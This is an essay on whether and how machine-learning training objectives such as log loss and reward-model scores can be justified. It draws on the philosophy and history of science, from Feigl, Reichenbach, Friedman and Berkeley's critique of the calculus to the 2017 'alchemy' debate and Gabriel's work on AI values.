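# Using an optimisation objective before its justification is settled

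## What a training objective is and what it would take to justify one

A machine-learning procedure changes a model to minimise or maximise a quantity called the training objective. Engineers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. They often keep an objective because the resulting models perform well, before anyone agrees on what a better score means or why it is worth having. Before computers existed, physicists, mathematicians and statisticians similarly relied on the principle of least action, Dirichlet's principle and the method of least squares while the reasons for all three were still in dispute. Some people think good performance is reason enough to use an objective, some think the justification must come first, and some accept its use within stated limits.

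### Parameters, losses and updates

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. The probabilities depend on the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual number of parameters between a billion and a trillion.

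Log loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts the next word. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, with the minus sign dropped. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.25 gives 1.39, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The training loss is the average of these losses over a very large body of text. Programmers usually call it cross-entropy, and minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood of the text, as *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) explains.

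The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An update moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four words and four parameters, one score per word. To turn the scores into probabilities, raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the total. With all four scores at zero, each word has probability 0.25. If the first word is the right one, the loss is 1.39, and the gradient is −0.75 for that word's score and +0.25 for each of the others. A step of size 1 in the opposite direction raises the right word's score to 0.75 and lowers the others to −0.25. The right word's probability is now 0.48, and the loss is 0.74.

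A real model differs mainly in scale. Its scores are computed from billions of parameters, and each training step is far smaller. Engineers estimate the gradient for each step from a small random batch of text, because computing it over the whole corpus would take too much computation. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average.

Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, traces the statistical sense of "loss" to Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1939 about errors in industrial production and noted that their importance could often be stated in money. Astronomers had earlier treated error as the gap between a measurement and an unknown true value. In machine learning, error is the gap between the model's output and a desired output, which somebody has to supply. For a language model in its first phase of training, the desired output is the next word of whatever text the engineers collected. Wald's manufacturer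 lost money when an estimate was off, but it is much less clear who loses what when a model gives a word a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### Rewards and reward models

Next-word prediction needs text that already contains the right word, and often no such text exists. For example, nobody has written out the ideal reply to every request a user might make. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's own outputs and making the higher-scoring ones more probable.

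In the simplest version, the update is the one above multiplied by the score. If the toy model randomly draws the second word and the reward is 1, the parameters move as they would if that word had been the right answer, and its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.48. If the reward is 0, the parameters don't change. If it is −1, the step is reversed and the probability drops to 0.11. Engineers commonly subtract the average reward first, so that below-average outputs become rarer, and limit the size of each step. With or without these changes, the text now comes from the model, and all the guidance about what is desirable has to come through the score.

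Sometimes a short program can supply the score, for instance by running code against its tests. No such program exists for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, so developers use a second model, called a reward model. They show people two answers to the same request and record which one each person prefers. They then train the reward model to give any answer a single score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. The usual method turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would choose the first answer, and applies log loss to the person's actual choice. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has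 read, and those scores serve as the reward.

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they want. The developer wants satisfied users, or perhaps users who are better off, but the score predicts which of two answers a rater would pick. Log loss is also a proxy when the aim is a useful assistant rather than a good predictor of text.

### Three questions to ask of any objective

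Justifying a training objective mathematically means establishing what the procedure actually optimises. A full mathematical justification would prove that the updates improve the stated quantity and that a best value exists for them to approach.

Whether a better score means what people say it means is a separate question. Claims that a lower loss shows more knowledge, or that a higher reward shows happier users, are interpretations of the objective, and the reasons for believing such a claim are its epistemic justification. The same score can be interpreted in several ways, some well supported and others hardly at all, so asking whether an objective is "meaningful" makes little sense without saying which claim is at stake.

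A normative justification gives reasons why anyone ought to want what the objective optimises for. These reasons concern people and their choices. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about algorithms generally in *Values in Machine Learning*, arguing that calling an algorithm value-laden says something about the engineers who designed it. Sterkenburg also adopts the philosopher Ward's distinction between the reasons that motivate a choice and the reasons that support it. Ward's example is a politician who owns a nursing home and votes for more generous healthcare for the elderly. He votes that way for the profit, but the reason that supports the vote is the unmet need for care. An engineer may likewise pick log loss because every software library includes it, which explains the choice but gives no one a reason to think it right.

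### How the answers come apart for log loss

Log loss is easiest to justify by its meaning, at least when it is interpreted as a score for probability forecasts. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent, and a forecaster's penalty is one minus the probability she gave to what happened. If she honestly says 70 per cent, her average penalty is 0.42. If she says 100 per cent, it is 0.30, so the scheme favours exaggeration. Under log loss, the honest forecast has a lower average penalty than any other, at 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a forecast of 90 per cent and 0.69 for 50 per cent.

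Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if only that distribution achieves it. Log loss is strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that the result also holds for predictions that depend on context. Next-word prediction is one such case, so the expected log loss is provably lowest when the model gives the true probabilities of what follows every stretch of text.

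The theorem is less informative about models that fall short of the optimum, as all models do in practice. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper, like log loss, but the two can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90 per cent, and one forecaster says 100 per cent while another says 75. The overconfident forecaster has the better expected Brier score, at 0.100 against 0.1125, but her expected log loss is infinite because she gave no probability to a dry day. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes such disagreements, and conclude that the choice of rule has to fit the application. That seems right, and it means the choice depends partly on a judgement about which errors matter, not on mathematics alone. Sterkenburg argues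 differently for a similar view, that the epistemic reasons for an algorithm are real but nobody can put them into practice without some value judgements.

The theorem does not support stronger interpretations. The true probabilities of text describe what people write, so a high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct". If 30 per cent of the relevant passages named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model with the lowest possible expected loss would give Sydney a probability of 0.3, and a model that gave it zero would score worse. Campolo describes a "slippery movement" from predicting the next word to claims that a model understands language. This move is easy to make because better predictors often do contain more knowledge, in some ordinary sense. However, that is an empirical finding about particular models and needs its own evidence.

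A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in the text. Suppose a model moves one per cent of its probability at every word from sensible continuations to absurd ones. Its average loss rises by only about 0.01, but a 500-word reply sampled directly from those probabilities would contain about five absurd words.

The theorem does not fully settle the mathematical question. Training lowers the average loss on the collected text, which is different from the expected loss on all text. If the model had no limits, the exact minimum of the training average would be a copy of the corpus frequencies. Aboulalaâ notes that such a copy is useless for writing anything new, since every sentence outside the corpus would have probability zero. Real models avoid this because similar contexts share parameters, so what the model learns from one sentence carries over to others. But the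 model generally cannot represent the true distribution, so estimation can at best approach the nearest distribution the model allows. The updates are not guaranteed to get there either. When David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams set out in 1986 how to compute gradients through several layers of a network, they could not prove that the procedure would avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. Campolo reports that they relied on simulations in which it worked on a wide range of tasks.

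Propriety means that the objective rewards honest forecasts of text, but it doesn't settle the normative question of whether a developer should want such forecasts. Someone who studies how English is written may want the true probabilities of English text for their own sake. A patient with a medical question wants a correct answer, and knowing how often the internet repeats a mistake doesn't help her.

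### Validation and vindication

Herbert Feigl, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, distinguished two kinds of justification. Validating a claim or rule means deriving it from principles already accepted, while vindicating a rule means showing that adopting it serves some end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl* explains the distinction through his ethics, in which a specific norm can be validated within an ethical system, but the system's highest principles can only be vindicated because there are no higher principles to derive them from. Feigl (1981) says in *Validation and Vindication* that his earlier essay on the subject also dealt with the principles of deduction and induction.

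Log loss can be validated up to a point. Aboulalaâ says it is the only scoring rule, apart from changes of scale and constant terms, that meets two conditions: honest probabilities should uniquely earn the best expected score, and the score should depend only on the probability given to the word that occurred. Aboulalaâ's reason for accepting the second condition, called locality, is largely practical, since it lets the score for a long text be split into a sum of scores for single words, but this reason is not decisive. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) describes work by Shao and colleagues, who score each next-word prediction separately and can therefore train language models on the Brier score and other non-local rules. So the derivation rests on a principle that people adopt for convenience, which is a ground for vindication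 rather than validation.

Feigl (1961) writes in *On the Vindication of Induction* that vindication applies to actions and that ordinary cases of it presuppose evidence. His example is a prospector, whose search is reasonable only if he has some ground to expect gold in the area. Feigl thought induction itself was a limiting case, because inductive evidence for induction would be circular. Training objectives are an ordinary case, so a developer who says that minimising log loss serves the aim of building a good assistant needs a record of cases in which lower loss went with better assistance. The developer also needs to say what the aim is, because an objective vindicated for translation is not automatically vindicated for medical advice. Even then, showing that an objective serves an aim does not show that the aim is good.

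Engineers kept using log loss with a strong answer to what it means under one narrow interpretation, an incomplete answer to what the training procedure optimises, and no mathematical answer to whether the objective is worth pursuing. Other objectives have different gaps. For a reward model, there may be a plausible account of why users' satisfaction matters but little evidence that the model's score tracks it. The question is which of these three answers may be missing while an objective stays in use.

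## The view that good performance is reason enough

Some people hold that a record of good results justifies keeping an objective, even if nobody has proved what the training procedure optimises or agreed on what a better score means. On this view, a developer who has watched translations improve as log loss fell has enough reason to keep using log loss. In Feigl's terms, she has a vindication and sees no need for a validation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in the same spirit, without proving that it would succeed.

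### Reichenbach's wager

Induction is the inference from cases people have observed to cases they haven't. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic cannot guarantee such inferences, and that citing their past success assumes what is in doubt. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepts both points but denies that a justification has to show that the conclusion is true. He imagines a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but is justified in operating because he knows that nothing else could.

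To apply this to induction, Reichenbach first had to state its aim, which he took to be finding the limit of a frequency, the value that a proportion settles towards as observations accumulate. If 70 of the first 100 seeds sprout, the inductive rule is to suppose that about 70 per cent will sprout in the long run, and to revise the figure as more results come in. If the proportion has a limit, then by definition it eventually comes within any given margin of that value, such as one percentage point, and stays there. Anyone who keeps following the rule will therefore end up close to the right figure. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Reichenbach concludes that induction is "the best wager we can lay". Even with a clairvoyant to consult, people would still need induction to check the clairvoyant's record.

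But many other rules have the same guarantee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. Suppose a rival rule adds 50 imaginary sprouting seeds and 50 imaginary failures to every count. After 7 successes in 10, Reichenbach's rule gives 70 per cent and the rival gives 52. After 7,000 in 10,000, the rival gives 69.8 per cent, and the gap keeps shrinking. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was simpler and, he thought, less risky, but the proof applies equally to the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* adds that he acknowledged that, without more assumptions, the proof doesn't show how soon the estimates become accurate. According to Kelly's *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, the argument has almost no following among philosophers today, though it inspired learning theory, a mathematical study of inductive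 methods.

Reichenbach still seems right that it can be reasonable to use a procedure without a proof that it will succeed, and his point applies to training objectives. But his physician recommends the operation because there is no alternative. That reason doesn't apply to log loss, since researchers have also trained language models on the Brier score. A developer who prefers log loss has to argue from its track record, as the economist Milton Friedman did for the theory that firms maximise profits.

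### Friedman's leaves and billiard players

In the theory that firms maximise profit, a firm expands each activity until the cost of a little more of it equals the extra revenue. Critics pointed out that businesspeople don't make these calculations. Managers often say that they set prices by average cost. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) replies that this doesn't matter. He argues that the only relevant test of a theory's validity is whether it correctly predicts the class of phenomena it was designed to explain.

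One of his examples is the density of leaves around a tree. Suppose someone predicts it by assuming that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as it can get, knows the relevant physics, and can move instantly to any free position. The hypothesis implies that leaves will generally be denser on the south side, but less so on the northern slope of a hill, and this fits what people observe. Leaves don't know any physics, but the hypothesis is only that their density is the same as if they did.

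Friedman makes the same argument about an expert billiard player. A good way to predict his shots is to assume he knows the mathematics of colliding balls and works out the best angle each time. He doesn't do this, and if asked he may say he "just figures it out". But he wouldn't be an expert unless he could reach roughly the same result by some other means.

Friedman thinks firms are like the billiard player. Whatever determines a manager's decisions, even habit or chance, firms whose behaviour happens to come close to maximising profits will prosper and grow, while the others lose money. He gives even more weight to the fact that economists had often applied the theory that firms maximise profits to particular problems without finding it contradicted. He sees little value in surveys that ask managers how they decide, and compares them to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians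 for their secret.

Unlike the leaf in Friedman's example, which doesn't maximise anything, a training procedure really does reduce the loss, however imperfectly. The "as if" applies to how people interpret that reduction. An engineer may treat a fall in log loss as if it were a gain in knowledge. Friedman would judge this by whether the predictions she bases on it come true, for example that the new model will answer more exam questions correctly. In *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, bcmullins draws a related parallel between the economists' dispute over realistic assumptions and the current one over whether people need to understand a model before relying on it.

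Friedman separates economics as a science of what is from judgements about what ought to be, and notes that two people can agree on all the consequences of a law while only one of them favours it. He does not claim that successful prediction settles what anyone should want, and the performance argument, which draws on his, does not settle it either.

### Looking under the hood

In *Philosophy of Economics Anthology*, the philosopher Hausman thinks Friedman's argument contains a simple fallacy, which he illustrates with a used car. A good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, but it doesn't follow that a buyer should judge it by a test drive alone and ignore what a mechanic finds in the engine. A test drive is only a small sample of how the car will drive. If the buyer could observe the car's whole future, she would have no reason to inspect the engine. Since she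 can't, the state of the engine is evidence about the driving she hasn't seen.

Friedman may be right that a good theory is one that predicts well in its own domain, but wrong that past predictions are the only evidence that it will. Hausman thinks the assumptions matter most when someone extends a theory to new circumstances or has to repair it after a failure. He accepts that some false assumptions are harmless, just as a broken air conditioner makes no difference to a car in Alaska. He also concedes that inspecting the assumptions matters less as a theory's track record grows, as with a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years.

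Friedman's essay provides the basis for a reply. He says that the circumstances in which a formula works are part of the hypothesis, and that people revise this part as they gain experience. He also says that a theory that succeeds for one purpose need not succeed for another. A theory that predicts how firms set prices may not predict whether there is enough evidence to prosecute them for conspiracy. Someone who accepts both points and tests a car in town will claim only that it drives well in town, and will test it again before taking it into the desert.

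He could add that inspecting assumptions can mislead. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives a drop of 16*t*² feet in *t* seconds, or 64 feet in two seconds. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch. A ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet starts in much thinner air, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth, but the formula does worse. It implies that the ball will pass 20,000 feet after 25 seconds, travelling at 800 feet per second and still accelerating. In fact, air resistance limits the ball to a top speed that it reaches well before the ground.

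This example also supports Hausman. Air resistance increases with speed, and anyone who knew that could have predicted the failure without a test from an aeroplane. Friedman himself mentions that a more general theory of falling bodies exists, and that it came largely from attempts to explain the simple theory's errors. Whoever was misled had checked the air pressure but overlooked the speed, which is a reason to inspect more carefully.

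On balance, Friedman's reply protects the performance argument but makes it more modest. It justifies using a tool where people have tested it, and it gives a sensible rule for extending the tested range. It helps much less when someone has to act in a new situation before she can run a test. Friedman accepts that her judgement then has to rest on whatever inadequate evidence is available. Hausman argues that knowledge of the mechanism is part of that evidence.

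### Prediction as a statistical culture

The statistician Leo Breiman described a similar division within his field in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). In what he called the "algorithmic modeling culture", as Campolo summarises it, an error is simply a wrong prediction and need not reveal anything about the process that produced the data. Supporters see this as an advantage, because earlier statisticians had read misleading theories into their models.

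Campolo's history gives a good example of what they wanted to avoid. In the nineteenth century, Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer turned social scientist, noticed that body measurements and crime counts followed much the same curve as errors in astronomy. Astronomers averaged their measurements to estimate a star's true position. Quetelet and others came to treat the average of a population as something equally real, and then as a standard for calling people normal or deviant. The curve fitted the data reasonably well, but this interpretation of the average did harm. Someone who used the curve only to predict how many conscripts would need large uniforms would have avoided the mistake.

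There is also a practical reason to judge by prediction. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, contrasted the methods that computers made possible with those of the 1920s, which assumed that the investigator knew the law behind the data except for a few unknown numbers. In problems with very many variables, such as recognising objects in photographs, investigators have no reliable knowledge of this kind, so they could not begin if they had to derive their objective from an accepted theory of the data. This is an argument for starting without a full justification. It gives no reason to stop looking for one, since Vapnik's own work shows that people can still theorise about learning in general.

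To start this way, researchers need to be able to tell which methods work. In machine learning they mostly rely on benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems with known answers and an agreed way of scoring. David Donoho, another statistician, argues that public competition on such benchmarks has done more than any single set of advances in model design to create a new kind of computational science. He calls it "frictionless reproducibility". Campolo is more cautious about such sweeping claims but agrees that measuring error is central to how the field works.

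Campolo quotes the opening of a well-known paper by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, who trained a network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. On test images, its first guess was wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, and its five best guesses all missed the right category 17.0 per cent of the time. Both error rates were considerably lower than the previous best. A reader can accept that result without having an opinion about what the training loss means.

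A benchmark can test a training objective because its score usually differs from that objective. Suppose two models classify two photographs as cat or dog. The first gives the right animal a probability of 0.45 both times, so it gets both photographs wrong, with an average log loss of 0.80. The second gives the right animal 0.55 and then 0.05, so it gets one photograph right, but its average log loss is 1.80. The second model has the better benchmark score despite its worse loss, and someone who wants correct labels should choose it. When models with lower loss also do better on the benchmark, as they often do, the agreement is evidence for the objective because they could have done worse.

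### The two premises

Good performance is reason enough to use an objective only if the developer has measured performance on what she wants and later cases resemble the ones she tested.

The desired result is easy to measure for photographs of cats but much harder to measure for many other aims. The economist Herbert Simon made this point against Friedman in a short 1963 comment, which Hausman reprints. Simon said that nobody had observed whether firms were at their most profitable positions, and that he could not imagine how anyone would, since an outside tester would be no better than the firm at finding the best position. Friedman could answer that economists test the theory through its consequences, such as the effect of a tax on prices. But he acknowledges that a price rise equal to the tax is consistent with both a competitive market and a monopoly, so passing that test does not show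 which account is right.

Developers face the same difficulty with a reward model, since people may prefer an answer that harms them. Even if a developer confirms that people benefit from the answers they approve of, this may not stay true, because training hard on a proxy can worsen what the proxy is meant to measure. This problem is called over-optimisation.

The premise about later cases gives a test score its predictive value. If a model mislabels 17 per cent of 10,000 photographs chosen at random from a collection, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on the whole collection is within about 0.7 percentage points of that figure. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it does require that the later photographs come from the same collection, in the same proportions.

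Suppose a model misreads 5 per cent of road signs photographed by day and 40 per cent of those photographed at night. If 95 per cent of the test photographs are daytime ones, its error rate on the test is 6.75 per cent. For a delivery company that drives half its routes after dark, the same model's error rate will be 22.5 per cent. Testing on more daytime photographs would make the first estimate more precise but no closer to the company's error rate. To foresee the problem, the developer has to know that the company drives at night and have some reason to think that darkness affects the model's accuracy.

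## The view that justification must come first

Some people think that no number of good results can take the place of a justification. The Irish philosopher and bishop George Berkeley gave an early and still forceful argument for this view in *The Analyst* (1734). He criticised the calculus, the method that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had developed for finding slopes, speeds and areas. He accepted that it solved problems the ancient geometers could not, but he thought mathematicians could not say why it worked.

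Berkeley had a religious motive. He addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician" and argued that anyone who accepted such obscure reasoning had no grounds for rejecting religion because of its mysteries. His mathematical objections don't depend on this motive.

### Berkeley's objection to the calculus

The slope of the curve *y* = *x*² is how fast *x*² grows compared with *x*. To find it, Newton increased *x* by a small amount, *o*. The square then becomes *x*² + 2*xo* + *o*², a growth of 2*xo* + *o*². Dividing this growth by *o* gives 2*x* + *o*. Newton then let *o* vanish, which leaves 2*x*. At *x* = 3 the slope is 6, which is correct.

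Berkeley pointed out that *o* cannot be zero when Newton divides by it but must be zero when he drops it. A mathematician may make either assumption but may not switch to the second and keep a result that required the first, a way of arguing that Berkeley said "would not be allowed of in Divinity". If *o* had been zero from the start, the square would not have grown and there would have been nothing to divide.

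Berkeley found a similar fault in Newton's rule for products. Suppose a rectangle measures 10 by 5 and each side grows by 1. The area rises from 50 to 66, a gain of 16, but the rule gives 15. Newton reached 15 by starting half a unit below the original sides and ending half a unit above them. The area then rises from 42.75 (9.5 × 4.5) to 57.75 (10.5 × 5.5), a gain of 15. Berkeley thought Newton's motive was obvious, since this method removes the unwanted 1, but he could see no legitimate reason for it.

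Berkeley still had to explain how bad reasoning led to correct answers, and he argued that the errors cancel. At *x* = 3, the curve *y* = *x*² has a height of 9 and a slope of 6, so the tangent there meets the horizontal axis 9/6 = 1.5 units back. To find this distance, mathematicians first drew a line through this point and another point on the curve, *v* units further along. That line meets the axis 9/(6 + *v*) units back. They made one error by treating the line as the tangent and a second by dropping *v*, and together the two errors gave the correct answer of 1.5.

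Berkeley said that mathematicians had arrived "though not at Science, yet at Truth", because they had made two mistakes that cancel. The first is treating a line that cuts the curve twice as a tangent, which makes the first distance too short. When *v* is 1, this distance is 9/7, or about 1.29, which is about 0.21 too small. The second mistake is throwing away *v*, which adds back exactly the missing amount. The errors cancel whatever the size of *v*, so mathematicians were wrong to suppose that the answer is correct because *v* is tiny.

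This explanation is limited because showing that the errors cancel requires already knowing the right tangent. For the parabola, Berkeley could check the tangent independently, using a theorem by the Greek geometer Apollonius. He had no general account of why the errors should cancel on curves that nobody had studied by other means. But that also supports his complaint, because someone who knows only that the errors have cancelled so far can't say when they might stop.

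Berkeley thought that Newton's followers had mistaken useful rules for certain truths. A true conclusion doesn't prove its premises. For example, "all birds are mammals" and "all dogs are birds" are both false, but together they imply that all dogs are mammals, which is true. Berkeley said that if mathematicians appealed to their record of correct results instead, they would be relying on induction and should stop claiming to have proofs. In a later reply to a critic, which IntraText reproduces, he acknowledged the full merit of "whatever is useful and true in the Mathematics".

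So Berkeley's objection applies to a developer who takes better exam results from models with lower log loss as proof that log loss measures understanding, but not to one who only reports those results.

### How long the answer took

According to the Mathematical Association of America, Berkeley's arguments helped prompt Colin Maclaurin and the Bernoullis to work on firmer foundations. Mathematicians eventually accepted an answer that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in the 1820s and Karl Weierstrass put into its modern form a few decades later. They defined the slope as a limit. The ratio 2*x* + *o* differs from 2*x* by *o*, so it is within 0.001 of 2*x* whenever *o* is smaller than 0.001, and the same holds for any other margin. The slope is 2*x* because no other number has this property. This definition avoids the contradiction because it never requires setting *o* to zero.

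In the early 1960s, more than 220 years after *The Analyst*, Abraham Robinson found another answer. He constructed a number system containing infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If *o* is an infinitesimal, the ratio 2*x* + *o* is infinitely close to 2*x*. Robinson defined the slope as the ordinary number infinitely close to the ratio, which made dropping *o* a kind of rounding with exact rules.

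Both answers kept the old results and replaced the reasoning. Berkeley was right that the proofs were bad, but if mathematicians had waited for good ones, they would have given up nearly a century of work in mechanics and astronomy. Better standards of proof sometimes cast doubt on accepted results, as when Weierstrass objected that users of Dirichlet's principle had assumed that a minimum exists.

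### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017, at the large machine-learning conference NIPS, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award for an influential earlier paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had accumulated tricks that worked well but that they poorly understood.

One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a network to keep their average and spread steady. It works very well in practice. The usual explanation was that it reduces "internal covariate shift", the constant change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) notes that this explanation may be wrong, and quotes a later paper that nevertheless presented it as well known. Researchers had good evidence that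 batch normalisation was useful, and they treated it as evidence for this explanation of why.

Rahimi also complained that training was fragile. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht mention cases in which changing the order of a computer's additions led gradient descent to very different solutions. The order matters because computers round each sum. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

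In the same post, Rahimi and Recht corrected another example. A training run had failed after a change in rounding, and a colleague found that the change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. They conceded that this was a software bug, not a weakness of the algorithm. It would have been hard to tell which it was from the failed run alone.

Their most important point for training objectives is that engineers adjust a network's design until the usual optimisers, the procedures that update its parameters, can train it. As a result, an optimiser that reduces the training error faster can produce a model that makes more errors on new data. If networks are fitted to optimisers in this way, the good results came from a combination of objective, network and optimiser, and are weak evidence about the objective by itself.

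Yann LeCun called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. LeCun was then at Facebook and had helped develop neural networks since the 1980s. He argued that engineering almost always comes before theory, as when people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He also said that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice.

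LeCun also thought demands for theory had already done harm. He said researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because training was not guaranteed to succeed, and turned to methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

LeCun had a personal stake in this history, and scarce data and slow computers probably also held neural networks back. But his argument is still serious, because a field that accepts only provable methods will favour those that are easy to prove things about, which may not be the ones that work best.

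The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical approaches are important and said that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by intuition. He and Recht weren't asking anyone to slow down, but they called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort". According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and other colleagues later proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked. Researchers can do all of this after an invention, to find out which part of it accounts for its success.

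Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but that AI had become too important in society to develop this way. The stakes matter, but so does whether anyone would notice a failure. The owner of a steam engine can tell when it fails, just as a programmer can tell when code fails its tests. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) compares early cryptography to alchemy, but failures in cryptography are harder to notice. A broken cipher looks the same to its users as a secure one, because an eavesdropper has every reason to keep quiet, so years of apparently successful use are weak evidence that it is secure. A model whose advice pleases people but harms them years later is more like the cipher, and LeCun's historical examples offer less reassurance about it.

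### The dispute in 2026

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still describe training large models as "more alchemy than science", but they think a theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to make numerical predictions that experiments can test, and they care less about worst-case guarantees. This is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for.

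One of their examples is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Engineers find a good rate by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. In the standard setup, the best rate falls as the network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model doesn't suit a large one. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant as width grows. Engineers can now tune a small model and use the same rate for the large one.

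Practice is ahead of theory even here. The derivation applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths. They also list basic unanswered questions, such as why some optimisers consistently beat others on large language models. Because they are theorists making the case for their own programme, their optimism about the next decade deserves some caution, while their admissions about what theory can't yet explain are more persuasive.

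LeCun could say that theory is arriving after the engineering, as he predicted, and Rahimi could say that theory proved useful once people worked on it. But neither could use this theory to decide what to train a model for, because Simon and colleagues take the objective as given, along with the data and the network. A complete theory of this kind could predict exactly how a model will come to satisfy its raters without settling whether models should be trained to satisfy them.

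### Reasons other people could accept

The demand for justification is a moral one when an objective affects people who didn't choose it. A developer who trains a model to rank job applicants decides what counts as a good applicant, and the applicants have to live with her decision. On this view, she owes them reasons they could accept. The model's high test score isn't such a reason, because it only shows that the model does well by the standard she chose.

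The philosopher Iason Gabriel makes an influential argument of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, and argues that choosing among them is partly a moral question. Because people disagree deeply about morality, he asks developers to look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than find the one true moral theory and build it in. He considers three ways to find these principles: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and combining people's views through a procedure such as voting.

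COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, shows why more testing can't justify an objective. As Sterkenburg recounts, critics objected that its rates of false alarms and missed cases differed between groups. Yet people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whichever group they belonged to. Equal error rates and equal reoffending rates at each score both sound fair, but researchers proved that a system can't have both except in special cases.

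A made-up example shows the conflict. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A system flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend, and it catches 80 per cent of those who will. But among people who would not have reoffended, it wrongly flags 20 per cent in the first group (10 of 50) and 5 per cent in the second (4 of 80). People can't work out which of these rates ought to be equal by measuring them more precisely.

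The weak point of Gabriel's approach is the word "could", which leaves unclear what kind of agreement is needed. If everyone affected must actually agree, one person can veto any objective. If it is enough that reasonable people would agree, a developer can imagine their agreement without asking them. Surveys of what people want help only partly, because preferences can be misinformed. The approach is most convincing when it rules out an objective for which a developer can offer no reason at all to the people harmed by the system's mistakes.

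### Whether a learning algorithm can be free of values

Some philosophers argue that values enter an algorithm even before anyone applies it to people. Gabbrielle Johnson's version of this argument, which Sterkenburg examines in detail, starts from the fact that data alone never determine what comes next. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. An algorithm needs a further principle, such as a preference for simplicity, to choose between them. Johnson argues that people's reasons for adopting such principles depend on social and political values, so the algorithm depends on those values too. One of her examples is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as the standard was simpler, and women took doses that were too high.

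Sterkenburg thinks the argument concludes too quickly that values must fill the gap left by the data, since a belief about the facts can fill it instead. For example, when LeCun and his colleagues designed a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. That assumption is about shapes, and they made it so that the network would read digits more accurately. The question of what ultimately justifies such assumptions is Hume's problem again, and social values don't solve it either.

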